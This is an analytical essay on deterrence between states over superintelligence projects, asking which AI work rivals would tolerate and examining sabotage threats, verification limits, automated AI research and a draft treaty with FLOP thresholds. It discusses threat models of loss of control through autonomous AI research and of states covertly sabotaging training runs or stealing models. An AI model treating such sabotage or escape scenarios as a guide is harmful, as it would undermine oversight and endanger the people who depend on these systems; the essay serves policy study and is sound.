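# Which AI projects would rival states have to tolerate? Separating acceptable from destabilizing AI development under deterrence

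## Why a threat against AI projects needs a list of what will be left alone

Deterrence means keeping a rival from doing something by convincing it that the attempt will fail or do it more harm than good. Some strategists now apply this idea, familiar from nuclear weapons, to superintelligence, meaning AI far better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue that great powers will deter one another from bids for AI dominance by threatening to sabotage them, a standoff they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). They expect rivals to feel threatened by any such bid, because a state that builds a superintelligence will endanger everyone if it loses control of it, and everyone else if it keeps control.

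As of late 2026, nobody has built a superintelligence, but the strongest AI systems carry out long tasks on their own, including a growing share of the research at the companies that make them. Armies have used AI tools in Ukraine and the Middle East. Washington and Beijing have published no agreement on which AI projects are prohibited or which are safe from attack. In September 2026 they agreed to set up a dialogue and a channel for AI incidents, but Lonergan (2026), in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, points out that these don't restrict AI work and can't be verified or enforced.

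Engineers train an AI model by running a vast number of calculations over data and adjusting the model until it performs well. Running the finished model, such as to answer a customer's question, is called inference. Both are measured in FLOPs, which are single arithmetic operations such as one multiplication. Training and inference can use the same chips in the same building, so it is hard to tell from a satellite photograph which one a data centre is doing. AI is also dual use, meaning that it has both civilian and military uses, and both harmless and dangerous ones. Even if a state truthfully reports how it uses a data centre today, that use may soon change. Nuclear specialists use the term "breakout time" for how long a state would need to get from permitted activity to the forbidden result once it decided to, and the same question arises for a data centre.

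### The promise inside the threat

Strategists distinguish deterrence by denial, which persuades a rival that its attempt will not succeed, from deterrence by punishment, which persuades it that the consequences of success will be too severe. Karl Mueller discusses both in his chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, though his question is how a state could deter attacks on its own AI. He adds that denial does little to deter a state that would lose almost nothing by trying. Sabotaging a rival's AI project is mostly denial, and the rival does seem to have enough to lose, because the largest AI projects are very expensive and a real chance of losing one ought to matter to whoever pays for it.

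Neither kind of threat works on a rival who expects it to be carried out regardless. The economist Thomas Schelling made this point in the 1960s. A gunman who says "One more step and I shoot" deters someone only if he also conveys, as Schelling put it in *The Art of Commitment*, "And if you stop I won't." Without this second part, the assurance, the other person has no reason to stop. *The Diplomacy of Violence* adds that the victim has to know what the threatener wants, and may also need to hear what the threatener does not want.

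The Toda Peace Institute's *Reassurance on the Korean Peninsula* distinguishes reassurance from coercive assurance, which is narrower. A state that reassures a rival tries to look less threatening in general, while a state that gives coercive assurance wants the rival to believe its threat and promises only that the harm depends on what the rival does. Applied to AI, the promise would be roughly that if the rival stays away from the projects the threatening state fears, the rest of its AI will be left alone. A government cannot make that promise without some idea of what "the rest" contains, so it needs a list, or at least a rule that both sides would apply in the same way.

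Governments have reasons to avoid writing such a list. An explicit red line, the point at which the threatened response should follow, makes a threat more believable, but Mueller notes that it also lets an opponent go right up to the line safely. A vaguer threat might keep the opponent further back, which makes sense if everything near the line is worthless. But AI work near the line may include products that millions of people use, and the vagueness that deters a rival from a dangerous project also leaves it unsure whether those products will be tolerated.

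The line also has to fall somewhere that both sides can see. Schelling illustrates what happens otherwise with a child told not to go in the water. He sits on the bank with his feet in, then stands up, then wades a little, and no step differs enough from the last to earn a scolding. Schelling calls these salami tactics, and they work wherever an activity grows by small degrees, as the computation used for AI models does. A threat against "too much" training would encourage each side to train a model slightly larger than the one its rival tolerated last year.

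AI also poses a problem because the laboratories are already at work. Schelling distinguishes deterrence, which asks a rival not to start something, from what he calls compellence, which asks it to act. He argues that making a rival stop an activity already under way has some of the character of compellence and raises questions that "do nothing" avoids, such as when the rival must stop and how far back it must go. Assurance is also harder to give, because a rival that retreats a mile has to believe that it will not be told to retreat another. A state that shut down one training run would want to know that its inference data centres were not next. This suggests that an assurance is easier to give when nobody has begun the forbidden activity.

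If the assurance fails, a state may expect an attack whatever it does. Schelling concludes that this belief gives the state more reason to do the forbidden thing, and to do it sooner. In the AI case, that would probably mean faster training, hidden sites and less attention to safety.

Such failures seem common. In *The Art of Coercion*, Pauly (2025) estimates that strong states' coercion succeeds only about a third of the time, and he blames much of the failure on targets who expect punishment even if they comply. His cases are the campaigns against the nuclear programmes of South Africa, Iraq, Libya and Iran. He describes an "assurance dilemma" in which the steps that make a threat credible also make the promise of restraint harder to believe. The same dilemma could easily arise with threats against AI projects. To threaten sabotage convincingly, a state needs spies in the rival's laboratories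 and hidden access to its computers, and a rival that discovers them will wonder whether the sabotage has already started.

Secret sabotage makes it harder for a state to trust a promise that its compliant projects will be left alone. In Schelling's account, every day that the rival stays back and nobody shoots confirms a deterrent assurance. Hendrycks and his co-authors remark that training runs are unpredictable even without interference, which gives cover to a saboteur. But a compliant state whose training run fails then cannot be sure that the failure was an accident, so it loses the daily confirmation that Schelling describes.

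Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) argue in *Against racing to AGI* that preventive war is especially plausible when a country cannot credibly commit not to use advanced AI to dominate its rivals. So a tolerated project needs a believable promise from the state that owns it not to use it this way, as well as one from the state that could attack it to leave it alone.

### Two ways to be wrong

Even if both promises are sincere, the threatening state still has to work out which projects are dangerous, and it can get this wrong. It might attack a harmless project, which would break its assurance and may start a needless war, or it might spare a dangerous one and allow what the threat was meant to prevent.

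An invented example shows how quickly the first error can pile up. Say there are 100 large data centres in the world and 2 of them host a destabilizing project, meaning one that rivals would threaten to disable because it could bring dominance or loss of control. Intelligence analysts are good at their job. They flag 90% of the guilty sites and only 10% of the innocent ones. On average, then:

- Of the 2 guilty sites, they flag 2 × 0.9 = 1.8.
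- Of the 98 innocent sites, they flag 98 × 0.1 = 9.8.
- They flag 11.6 sites altogether, and 9.8 of those, or about 84%, are innocent.

The analysts classify nine sites in ten correctly, but if a government struck every site they flagged, more than four in five of its targets would be harmless. Dangerous projects are so rare that even a low rate of false alarms among the many harmless sites produces far more false alarms than true ones. For half of the flagged sites to be dangerous, the analysts would have to cut their false alarm rate from 10% to under 2%.

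They could do that by demanding stronger evidence, but they would miss more guilty sites. Suppose the stricter standard flags 1% of innocent sites and 60% of guilty ones. The list shrinks to about 2.2 sites, a little over half of them guilty, but the chance of missing at least one of the two dangerous projects rises from 19% to 64% if the misses are independent. A government that fears a rival's superintelligence above all else will dislike that trade and will probably drift back to the looser standard.

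A state that owns 49 of the innocent sites, half the total, and has no destabilizing project would still have about five data centres on the looser list. If the errors are independent, the chance that none of its sites is listed is below 1%. An innocent site is much safer than a guilty one, but a state that complies perfectly can still expect to lose some of its sites, so even a sincere assurance is worth little to it.

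The obvious remedy is better information. A second check on the flagged sites, as accurate as the first and independent of it, would leave 1.6 guilty sites and 1 innocent one. Independence is hard to achieve, because two satellite photos of the same roof will lead to the same mistake. An inspector inside the building might avoid that mistake, but the state might refuse to let the inspector in.

### When can outsiders tell?

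Political scientists have studied that problem for weapons. Their work goes back to Robert Jervis, who argued in 1978 that states find it easier to cooperate when they can tell one another's offensive arms from defensive ones. In *Dual Use Deception* (*International Organization*, 2023), Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe turned to the distinction between military and civilian use. They describe every technology by two properties.

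One factor is distinguishability, or how easily an outsider can tell a technology's military use from its civilian one. It has four parts. The first is physical appearance. A battleship does not look like a cargo ship, but a microbe for a vaccine laboratory may look just like one for a weapon. The second is the path of development, since some civilian and military products are made with the same equipment. The third is deployment, meaning where and how the owner keeps the asset. The fourth is speed of conversion, which is closely related to breakout time. The longer a civilian asset takes to become a military one, the longer others have to notice.

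The other property is integration, or how widely armed forces and the civilian economy use the technology. The more widely a technology is used, the more inspectors learn beyond what they came to check. Someone who visits a drone factory to look for armed drones also sees the power systems, production methods and weak points of every other drone built there.

States need intrusive inspection when a technology's uses are hard to tell apart, but they cannot safely allow it if the technology is also widespread. Vaynman and Volpe tested this against 24 armament technologies, which made 29 cases because some changed category over time.

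| Can outsiders tell the uses apart? | How widespread is the technology? | Examples | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easily | Few uses | Long-range rockets after 1970 | Agreements in both cases |
| Easily | Many uses | Warships, aircraft | Agreements in all 16 cases, though victors dictated three |
| With difficulty | Few uses | Nuclear and chemical technology | Agreements in three of six cases, two with intrusive inspection |
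| With difficulty | Many uses | Cyber weapons, recent drones, space technology since 1970 | One agreement in five cases, the biological weapons ban, with no verification |

They call the bottom row the "dead zone". Anti-satellite weapons show how states end up there. A spacecraft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also wreck it. In the late 1970s, Soviet negotiators wanted the American Space Shuttle on the list of banned weapons. The Americans insisted it was civilian but struggled to find a way for Moscow to verify that. By 1984 the Reagan administration was telling Congress that nobody could verify a comprehensive ban without inspections, and that inspections would disclose too much.

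Nuclear technology is just as ambiguous, because one plant can enrich uranium for a power station or for a bomb. But it is housed in a few special facilities, where an inspector learns little about the host's tanks or aircraft. West German officials worried in 1967 that the Soviet Union would use international inspectors to spy on their nuclear industry. They also saw that inspection would show Moscow they were not building a bomb, and so weaken Soviet reasons to attack. A deterrence regime for AI would need the same exchange, in which a state gives up some secrecy in return for some safety.

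In 2023 Vaynman and Volpe forecast that AI would fall in the dead zone for arms control, because the signs of military use lie deep in software and the technology is spreading widely. They suggested that states regulate behaviour instead of capabilities, but conceded that a state could then respond only after the damage was done. That may be tolerable for most weapons, but it seems unworkable for a superintelligence if a successful project would leave its rivals unable to respond.

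The forecast deserves some weight, but less than the table might suggest. The dead zone holds only five cases, and Vaynman and Volpe list no attempt at an agreement for one of them, motor vehicles. AI is not among the 24 technologies. Their rules exclude anything that merely enhances other weapons, partly because states gain little from mutual restraint over such things, and that reason would hardly apply to superintelligence. They also ask whether a use is military or civilian, while a rival who fears superintelligence would worry about a civilian company's largest training run and might ignore an army's logistics software. AI as a whole can be widespread while the feared projects are few and enormous, which would put those projects nearer to the nuclear row. So any proposed exemption has to be judged on more specific questions: whether an outsider can tell the permitted work from the feared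 work, how long conversion would take, and what else an inspector would learn by looking.

These answers can change over time, including through policy. In 1964 a proposed freeze on ballistic missiles failed largely because Soviet space rockets and missiles shared boosters and launch sites, and Moscow refused the inspections that could have told them apart. Within a decade the missiles had moved into hardened underground silos while the space rockets had stayed on open pads, and the United States stopped asking for inspections. In their later chapter for Kreps and colleagues, Vaynman and Volpe hope for a similar change with AI, for instance by having the leading states and companies put military systems on separate hardware or give them verifiable digital marks. The comparison is weak in one respect, because each superpower put its missiles in silos to protect them from attack, and the visible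 difference was a side effect. A digital mark offers no such protection, and a state with a project to hide would leave it off.

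## The 2025 proposal to spare "acceptable use"

The argument for sabotage in *Superintelligence Strategy* applies whether or not the builder of a superintelligence keeps control of it. If the builder does keep control, Hendrycks and colleagues expect rivals to fear a strategic monopoly, meaning the builder's power to impose its will on all other states, even those with nuclear weapons. Promises would not remove that fear. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) remark that Russia would take no comfort from an American assurance to use a superintelligence only for peaceful purposes.

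In a third case, the builder keeps control and gains only a modest lead. Rivals could tolerate that, but they might not recognize it in advance. Hendrycks and colleagues write that superpowers "will not accept a large disadvantage in AI capabilities". Taken literally, this would cover a country that had pulled ahead by selling office software. Without some exemption for ordinary AI work, the threat would extend to most of the industry.

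They expect states to respond in steps, on what they call an escalation ladder. On the lowest rung, spies read a laboratory's messages and break into its staff's phones. Next comes covert sabotage, such as stealing a model or making a training run go subtly wrong. After that come open cyberattacks on data centres and the power plants that supply them, then physical attacks on the same targets. The top rung is large attacks on many data centres and threats against targets unrelated to AI. They think both sides should know the ladder, so that neither mistakes a cyberattack for the start of a war. But an exemption could hold only on the lower rungs, because a power plant may also supply a town, and a state that attacks many data centres at once is no longer distinguishing dangerous projects from harmless ones.

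### What the exemption covers

In a four-sentence passage on acceptable use, Hendrycks and colleagues argue that the threat of sabotage gives a state leverage to demand inspections and other transparency, so that it doesn't have to rely on spies alone when deciding whether to attack. Coordination could then lower the risk of hitting data centres that "merely run consumer-facing AI services". They compare this to the Open Skies Treaty, under which states flew unarmed aircraft over one another's territory to show that neither side was hiding missiles. They hope better information would have this effect, but the passage includes no promise to spare any project.

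The proposal's only example of acceptable use is consumer services, so readers have to infer the rest from its other recommendations. It recommends deterrence for only two dangers, superweapons and loss of control over automated AI research. For economic rivalry it recommends competing, and for terrorism it recommends keeping chips and dangerous models away from people who would misuse them.

| Kind of AI work | Place in the proposal |
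|---|---|
| Consumer-facing services | Explicitly acceptable |
| Chip manufacture, business use of AI agents | The authors recommend it to states, so presumably acceptable |
| Drones, military command, cyber operations | The authors recommend it, with no stated upper limit |
| AI-assisted AI research under human direction | Distinct from recursion, but with no stated status |
| Training a more capable general model | No stated status |
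| Intelligence recursion | A target, though a slow one under international supervision might come later |
| Any other bid for strategic monopoly | A target |

An intelligence recursion is fully autonomous AI research, in which AI systems design their successors. The proposal describes an AI that does world-class research at 100 times human speed, with 10,000 copies working around the clock. In theory, they would equal a million human researchers. According to the proposal, even a tenfold overall speed-up, which would fit a decade of progress into a year, could let one state outpace the rest.

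The military row leaves the limit of acceptable use unclear. The proposal advises states to use AI in cyber offence. It also describes "subnuclear dominance", which differs from a strategic monopoly in that a state can subdue its rivals without undoing nuclear deterrence, and one example is a cyberweapon that suddenly destroys a country's critical infrastructure. Acceptable use presumably ends somewhere between an ordinary hacking tool and that weapon, but the proposal doesn't specify where. It also doesn't specify whether a state should act against a rival's recursion when the rival plans it, prepares for it or starts it.

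Any such detail would be useless under the paper's own standard, which is that a state can expect rivals to disable its project "if any rival believes it poses an unacceptable risk". A government that has checked its projects against a rule still can't know what a foreign intelligence agency will believe about them next year.

### Seven conditions for deterrence

David Abecassis works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants to stop the development of superintelligence. In MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025), he lists seven conditions for successful deterrence and finds that the proposal struggles with most of them. Applied to a line between acceptable use and recursion, with verdicts close to his own, they come out like this:

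| Condition | Does the line meet it? |
|---|---|
| The rival cannot do the unwanted thing without crossing the line | Doubtful, because general progress may lead to the same place |
| Others can monitor the line | Poorly, since the evidence is inside laboratories |
| States can communicate the line clearly | Partly: "fully autonomous research" is easy to say and hard to apply |
| The threatening state is able to act | Partly: sabotage would probably delay a project without ending it |
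| It is believably willing to act | Plausible for hacking, less so for missiles |
| The harm outweighs what the rival would gain | Doubtful, if the prize is dominance and the penalty is a delay |
| The rival responds to costs and benefits | Uncertain, since fear could make leaders cautious or reckless |

There is little evidence on what sabotage can achieve. Abecassis notes that Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, probably affected only 11% of its potential targets, and that AI developers could restore a copy of their model saved before an attack. Sabotage also didn't stop AI development in any of the tabletop exercises he has taken part in about a race to superintelligence. He admits that this is a small sample, and the results of such exercises also depend on their designers' assumptions.

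Nothing on his list requires the threatening state to leave a compliant rival alone, which matters because of an early objection to MAIM. In a critique published by RAND, an American research institute, Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr argued that a state loses about as much by halting an AI programme as by having it attacked, so the threat gives it little reason to halt. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that threats against the riskiest methods would at least push a rival towards safer ones. That answer works only if the safer methods are exempt. A state that could keep its commercial and scientific AI by giving up recursion would lose much less by complying than by being attacked, but if it expects to lose everything anyway, the RAND objection holds.

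### Can the line hold?

Most AI progress is not aimed at recursion, but Abecassis points out that a model built to be the best at programming will probably be better at AI research too. Developers can't predict how good their next model will be at finding software flaws, and they can improve a model considerably after its main training, partly by giving it better tools. Foreign governments know less than developers do. One defence of the distinction between acceptable and destabilizing projects is that recursion is a way of using AI, so a state can own a very capable model without starting recursion. The distinction then holds, but the state could turn the tolerated model to the forbidden use simply by deciding to.

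That distance worries Abecassis most. He thinks the breakout from acceptable work, such as autonomous software development, to a decisive advantage is so short that no rival could realistically watch closely enough or react fast enough. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections give a recursion months to years to produce a superintelligence. But a rival can use only the time left after it has noticed the recursion, confirmed it and decided to act. If those steps take three months and research is running at ten times its usual speed, the project will make two and a half years' worth of ordinary progress in the meantime. So their reply may hold if the recursion takes two years, but probably not if it takes four months.

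A state could also move toward recursion in steps too small to provoke a response. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, contrast this with a nuclear attack, which nobody could mistake for a small step. Hendrycks and Khoja respond that deterrence doesn't need precise red lines. American generals have indicated that they would answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack with nuclear weapons, and no rival has tested that threshold by taking down the American power grid. Laws that require "reasonable" behaviour also work without an exact definition.

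These examples show that a vague threat can deter, but an exemption also has to reassure. No country needs to attack a power grid, so all of them can stay far from that line without giving anything up, whereas staying far from recursion means forgoing software they want. Courts also decide case by case what counts as reasonable, but no court could settle such a question between Washington and Beijing.

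Their other suggestion is more promising. Governments could keep discussing how they would respond to particular developments, and so make a vague line clearer over time. Hendrycks and Khoja add that if talk fails, the rival will learn from early escalation that it has crossed a line. That may be true of open attacks, but covert sabotage comes earlier on the escalation ladder, and a laboratory that blames a failed training run on faulty chips won't know it has crossed a line.

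To Abecassis, the demand for inspections looks circular. A state wants inspections to find out whether its rival has crossed the line, but to get them it must threaten to attack if the rival crosses it, which the state cannot yet detect. He suggests that states could avoid this problem by threatening things not clearly connected to dangerous AI work, including harmless AI projects, the acceptable use that the proposal is meant to spare.

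He overstates the problem somewhat. States can already spy on AI companies, whose security Hendrycks and Khoja call remarkably lax, and could base their first threats on what they learn. Inspections could then replace some of the spying and support earlier and more exact red lines. The exemption would be weakest at the start, when it would depend on espionage and neither side would have any practice in telling harmless projects from dangerous ones.

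Jason Ross Arnold doubts that the United States or China would distinguish acceptable projects from destabilizing ones accurately and in time. In AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), he gives the example of China stockpiling chips for a national cloud service while Washington concludes that it is racing for superintelligence. Analysts could also make the opposite error, missing a new kind of model because they were counting chips. His evidence is DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, which seems to have surprised American officials. Its developers needed much less money and equipment than their American competitors. Arnold adds that progress may come in bursts, that many laboratories in many places are at work, and that spying for safety looks just like stealing secrets to win the race.

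DeepSeek's success is weaker evidence than it looks, since it brought a Chinese company closer to the leaders, not far ahead of them. Arnold argues more convincingly that uncertainty could lead a government to attack, because retaliation may look less dangerous than the permanent domination it risks by waiting for better information. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that poor visibility would cause trouble in any race to superintelligence, with or without MAIM. That is a fair argument for preferring MAIM to an uncontrolled race, but it does little to support the exemption, which is useful only if states can see well enough to apply it.

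Hendrycks and Khoja have a better case against comparisons with nuclear deterrence. Wildeford and Delaney list seven features that made nuclear deterrence work, including clear attribution of attacks and weapons that survive a first strike, and find that AI sabotage lacks or may lack most of them. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that a state sabotages an AI project to stop it, not to retaliate, so it needs neither attribution nor weapons that survive a first strike. This seems right. But the list also includes a clear red line and clear visibility, and a state needs both to know which projects to leave alone.

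Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, rejects the search for a line between acceptable and destabilizing projects. He repeats the RAND critique that there is no obvious threshold for an attack, and its warning of a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror". He expects superintelligence to arrive in many steps, at different speeds in different fields, with no single moment at which one country becomes supreme. Washington and Beijing could then formally promise not to attack each other's AI progress, and each could make its society harder to damage. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also relies on resilience. Mazarr's promise would be simple to state because it exempts all AI development from attack, but for the same reason a government that believed recursive self-improvement was under way would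 be tempted to break it. He concedes that such beliefs could destabilize the balance even if they were wrong.

### One estimate of the odds

Delaney, in *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence*, put numbers on the proposal. For simplicity he assumed that the United States leads and China threatens. He gave three estimates, each conditional on the ones before:

- 70% that China will expect near-total disempowerment if the United States alone builds a superintelligence.
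- 60% that China will then take action that delays American AI development by at least six months.
- 60% that the United States will then back down instead of risking a world war.

The three estimates multiply to 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.252, or about 25%. Delaney describes this as the chance that such dynamics slow AI development by at least six months. But by his definitions, the delay has already happened at the second step, which has a probability of 0.7 × 0.6 = 42%. The 25% is better read as the chance of a delay followed by American acquiescence. It is also sensitive to small changes in the estimates, rising to 39% if each is ten points higher and falling to 15% if each is ten points lower.

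These are one analyst's judgements, and we can learn little from them about acceptable use. The actions Delaney considers range from cyberattacks to a nuclear explosion high above the United States that would wreck electronics across the country. His 25% could include an attack like that, which would not spare everyday AI services. The chance of a delay that does spare them must be lower, and he notes that whether any such standoff would last is a further question.

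### Looking for a step between assisted and automated research

If recursion is the line, there should be some point at which AI-assisted research becomes automated research. *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (OpenAI, 2026) reports on the company's own progress in that direction. It estimates that OpenAI's AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks on their own, completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks unaided in October 2026, up from 23% in March. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that the agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference. Researchers chose which tasks to hand over, so the 46% is not the share of OpenAI's research that is automated.

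An earlier release, OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026), shows that people still set the priorities that summer and judged which ideas to pursue, while high-level planning made up a minimal share of the agents' output. More than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. But by mid-August the agents were putting in 3.1 workdays for every human workday, up from less than one before June. The point at which agents began to work more than humans might have served as a threshold, but the public learned of it only in September. OpenAI hopes to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

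These figures show fast progress, such as a success rate that doubles in seven months, but no clear point at which assisted research becomes automated research. A line at "fully autonomous" research seems sharp, but it may come too late. Suppose that AI does 90% of the work in a research programme almost instantly, and people still do the other 10%. The programme then takes a tenth of the time. This is the tenfold speed-up that worries Hendrycks and colleagues, yet the programme isn't fully autonomous. Real agents take time and compete for chips, so the gain would be smaller, but the line would still miss much of the danger. A laboratory could also stay below the line by keeping one person to approve whatever the agents propose. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that human oversight of military AI could shrink to a reflexive click on "accept", and the same could happen in AI research.

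The change would be hard to see from outside, because a laboratory could stop asking people for approval without moving any chips. In August 2026, for example, OpenAI restricted work on a model called Astra after early signs that it might have critical hacking abilities. OpenAI reports that in the following week, the computing power used for one type of training on Astra-class models fell by 59%, but increases for other models offset about 85% of the drop, so the total hardly changed. An outsider who measured only the total would have missed a major change in how the chips were used.

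The laboratory's records of how often people intervene and who chooses the next experiment are better evidence, but a rival would need access to them and some reason to trust them. Even then, judging what the models can do is getting harder as their capabilities improve (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues at METR, 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*).

Abecassis would therefore draw the line much earlier, at the manufacture of advanced chips or the concentration of computing power in data centres. Outsiders could monitor both far more easily than a laboratory's decisions. He accepts that this would delay some of AI's benefits. It would also shrink the exemption, because the large data centres that run consumer services would cross the line unless states wrote a separate rule for them.

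## A draft treaty that lists permitted and forbidden AI work

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is a draft treaty with fifteen articles. Its four drafters, who all work at MIRI, want the United States and China to lead a coalition that halts progress towards superintelligence until developers know how to build it safely, which could take decades. No government has adopted the draft, and the drafters call its numbers guesses. But it is probably the most detailed attempt so far to list which AI work a state may do, and many of its limits apply to things inspectors could measure.

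### Where the lines run

The draft sorts AI work mainly by the number of FLOPs it takes:

| Activity | FLOPs | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Up to 10²² | Free, with no report |
| Training | 10²² to 10²⁴ | Advance report, written approval and monitoring |
| Training a new model | Over 10²⁴ | Prohibited |
| Further training of a finished model | Over 10²³ | Prohibited |
| Running an existing model | No limit | Permitted, but large groups of chips are monitored |

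A run of 10²⁴ FLOPs costs around a million dollars, which is little by industry standards. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model near the state of the art in August 2025, took about three times as much compute. According to MIRI's *Summary* of the draft, about 30 models were above 10²⁵ FLOPs as of 2025. The European Union's AI Act and a California law also use FLOP thresholds, at 10²⁵ and 10²⁶, but developers who pass them may still go ahead if they meet extra duties.

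In the middle band, a developer has to hand over its training code, its data and an estimate of the FLOPs. An American and a Chinese inspector, both on site, must then approve the run in writing. The developer may use only techniques on an official whitelist, and officials can pause the run if the model shows worrying abilities.

The treaty would work only if inspectors knew where the chips were. Each state would therefore have 120 days to move every group of chips above 16 H100-equivalents into declared data centres. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. At half their top speed, they would reach 10²² FLOPs in about a week but would need two years to reach 10²⁴. Someone with one unmonitored site of that size could secretly complete a training run that should have been monitored, but would struggle to complete a prohibited one.

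Someone could link thousands of small sites over the internet. To make this harder, MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) added a limit of 1,280 gigabytes of chip memory per unmonitored site, which nearly doubles the cost of secretly training a frontier-scale model. The cost is still not prohibitive. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of its recent workshop papers reports that simulations suggest hardware costing under $4 billion, spread across small sites, could exceed even 10²⁶ FLOPs.

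Article VIII also restricts research, because better algorithms would otherwise make up for the missing chips. The restrictions cover methods that make general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train, methods for training across scattered sites, and improvements in the design or manufacture of AI chips. Officials would sort this work into controlled research, which goes ahead under monitoring, and banned research, which nobody may do, fund, teach or publish. Research on applications such as medical diagnosis or climate modelling stays unrestricted as long as it does not make AI more capable in general.

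The draft treaty lets people keep using models that exist when the agreement begins, however large. Scher and colleagues allowed this because, in August 2025, the models did not obviously seem able to bring superintelligence much closer by doing research themselves. That judgement is less secure now that OpenAI's agents complete many short research tasks unaided, and a treaty signed today would exempt those agents too. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) still treats existing models as safe enough to leave running. But he warns that once a model can automate AI research, inspectors will have to watch what people run as well as what they train, even on small clusters, and that this may be too difficult. The exemption therefore becomes riskier with each generation of models released before the treaty is signed.

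### Four projects under the rules

Four hypothetical projects show how the rules would work. By a common rule of thumb, the number of FLOPs needed for training is about six times the number of parameters (adjustable numbers inside the model) times the number of tokens (fragments of text) in the training data.

A hospital that runs an existing chatbot to summarize patients' notes faces no FLOP limit, because this is inference. It can keep a few chips on site, but if it owns more than 16 H100-equivalents, it may have to move them to a declared data centre, where it still owns them and uses them remotely. The hospital could still lose its chatbot even if it follows the rules, because Article VII requires a data centre to switch off its chips if inspectors can't verify what the chips are doing.

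Suppose a university trains a model with 1 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens. That takes 6 × 10⁹ × 10¹¹ = 6 × 10²⁰ FLOPs, so it needs no permission. If the same group then wants to train a model with 7 billion parameters on a trillion tokens, that takes 4.2 × 10²² FLOPs, so the group needs both inspectors' signatures and may use only whitelisted techniques. University researchers often train models to test new techniques, so the whitelist may be a bigger problem for them than the FLOP limit.

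A firm that fine-tunes a 70-billion-parameter model on a billion tokens of its customers' emails would use about 4 × 10²⁰ FLOPs, which the treaty allows without a report. The firm would have to report a run of more than about 24 billion tokens and could not exceed about 240 billion, which is far more email than most firms have. But the limits apply to each run, and the articles have no explicit rule for adding up successive runs on the same model, so a firm could train one model ten times, each time just under the limit. Inspectors would see runs of that size and could refuse the next one, but negotiators would probably want to limit the total as well.

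Three researchers are looking for an algorithm that would train language models with a tenth of the usual computing power. They use eight chips and stay under every hardware limit. Theirs is still the only one of the four projects that the treaty would probably ban outright, because Article VIII restricts research that would "dramatically reduce" the computing power needed for general-purpose AI, whatever the size of the experiment.

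Their project is also the hardest to find. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites Barnett's finding that researchers developed around half of the innovations behind two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, with less than 8 H100-equivalents. Scher considers that amount of hardware effectively undetectable.

The three researchers would be free to pursue their method if it worked only for reading X-rays. But they may not know in advance whether it does, since a cheaper way to train one kind of model often works for others. Scher leaves open which research governments should restrict, so researchers cannot yet use the draft to tell whether a borderline project would be legal.

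### Who can move the lines

An Executive Council, initially only the United States and China, would govern the agreement by consensus. Under it, a Coalition Technical Body led by a Director-General whom the council appoints would do the daily work. This body could change the thresholds and grant carve-outs for activities that the Director-General considers safe. The draft's examples are medical technology, self-driving vehicles and safety evaluations. A project with a carve-out might exceed 10²⁴ FLOPs under supervision. Either council member could veto any of these decisions.

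An earlier version spread this power more widely. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, from the website of the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, let a council of 15 states grant a carve-out by a two-thirds vote. It also let a developer in the middle band go ahead if the international agency neither answered nor asked for more time within 30 days. Under the November draft, a developer has to wait for both signatures. Article IV does not limit the grounds on which an inspector may refuse, so an American or Chinese official could refuse to sign just to slow down a competitor from the other country. That is a serious weakness in a list of tolerated activities, because a project in the middle band is tolerated only as long as the rival agrees.

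The Director-General could also change a threshold immediately if waiting would pose a security risk. The change would lapse after 30 days unless the council approved it. Officials would need this power if someone discovered a much better algorithm, but it could also make a legal project prohibited within a day.

### Why the line is so far back

Scher and colleagues do not think a model trained with slightly more than 10²⁴ FLOPs would be dangerous today. MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* explains that developers can't know what a model will be able to do until they have trained it, and that nobody knows how many FLOPs a superintelligence would take. MIRI compares this to driving through fog towards a cliff at an unknown distance, where the right decision is to brake. It also allowed for a delay of one or two years before a treaty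 took effect. If training became three times as efficient each year, a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOPs would by then be as capable as one trained with 3 to 9 × 10²⁴ FLOPs at the time of writing.

A good reason to stop dangerous models at the training stage is that compliance is easier to check then. Barnett notes that a model may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run. Once a model exists, its owner can easily copy it and cannot prove to a rival that every copy is gone.

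But ease of checking favours a limit higher than 10²⁴, as MIRI points out, because 100,000 chips on a run of 10²⁶ FLOPs are much easier to notice than 1,000 chips on a run of 10²⁴. MIRI mostly set this aside, and it admits that nobody could reliably monitor clusters as small as 16 chips. The draft's low limit therefore gives a larger margin for error but weakens checks on small sites, which is a problem for an agreement between states that don't trust each other.

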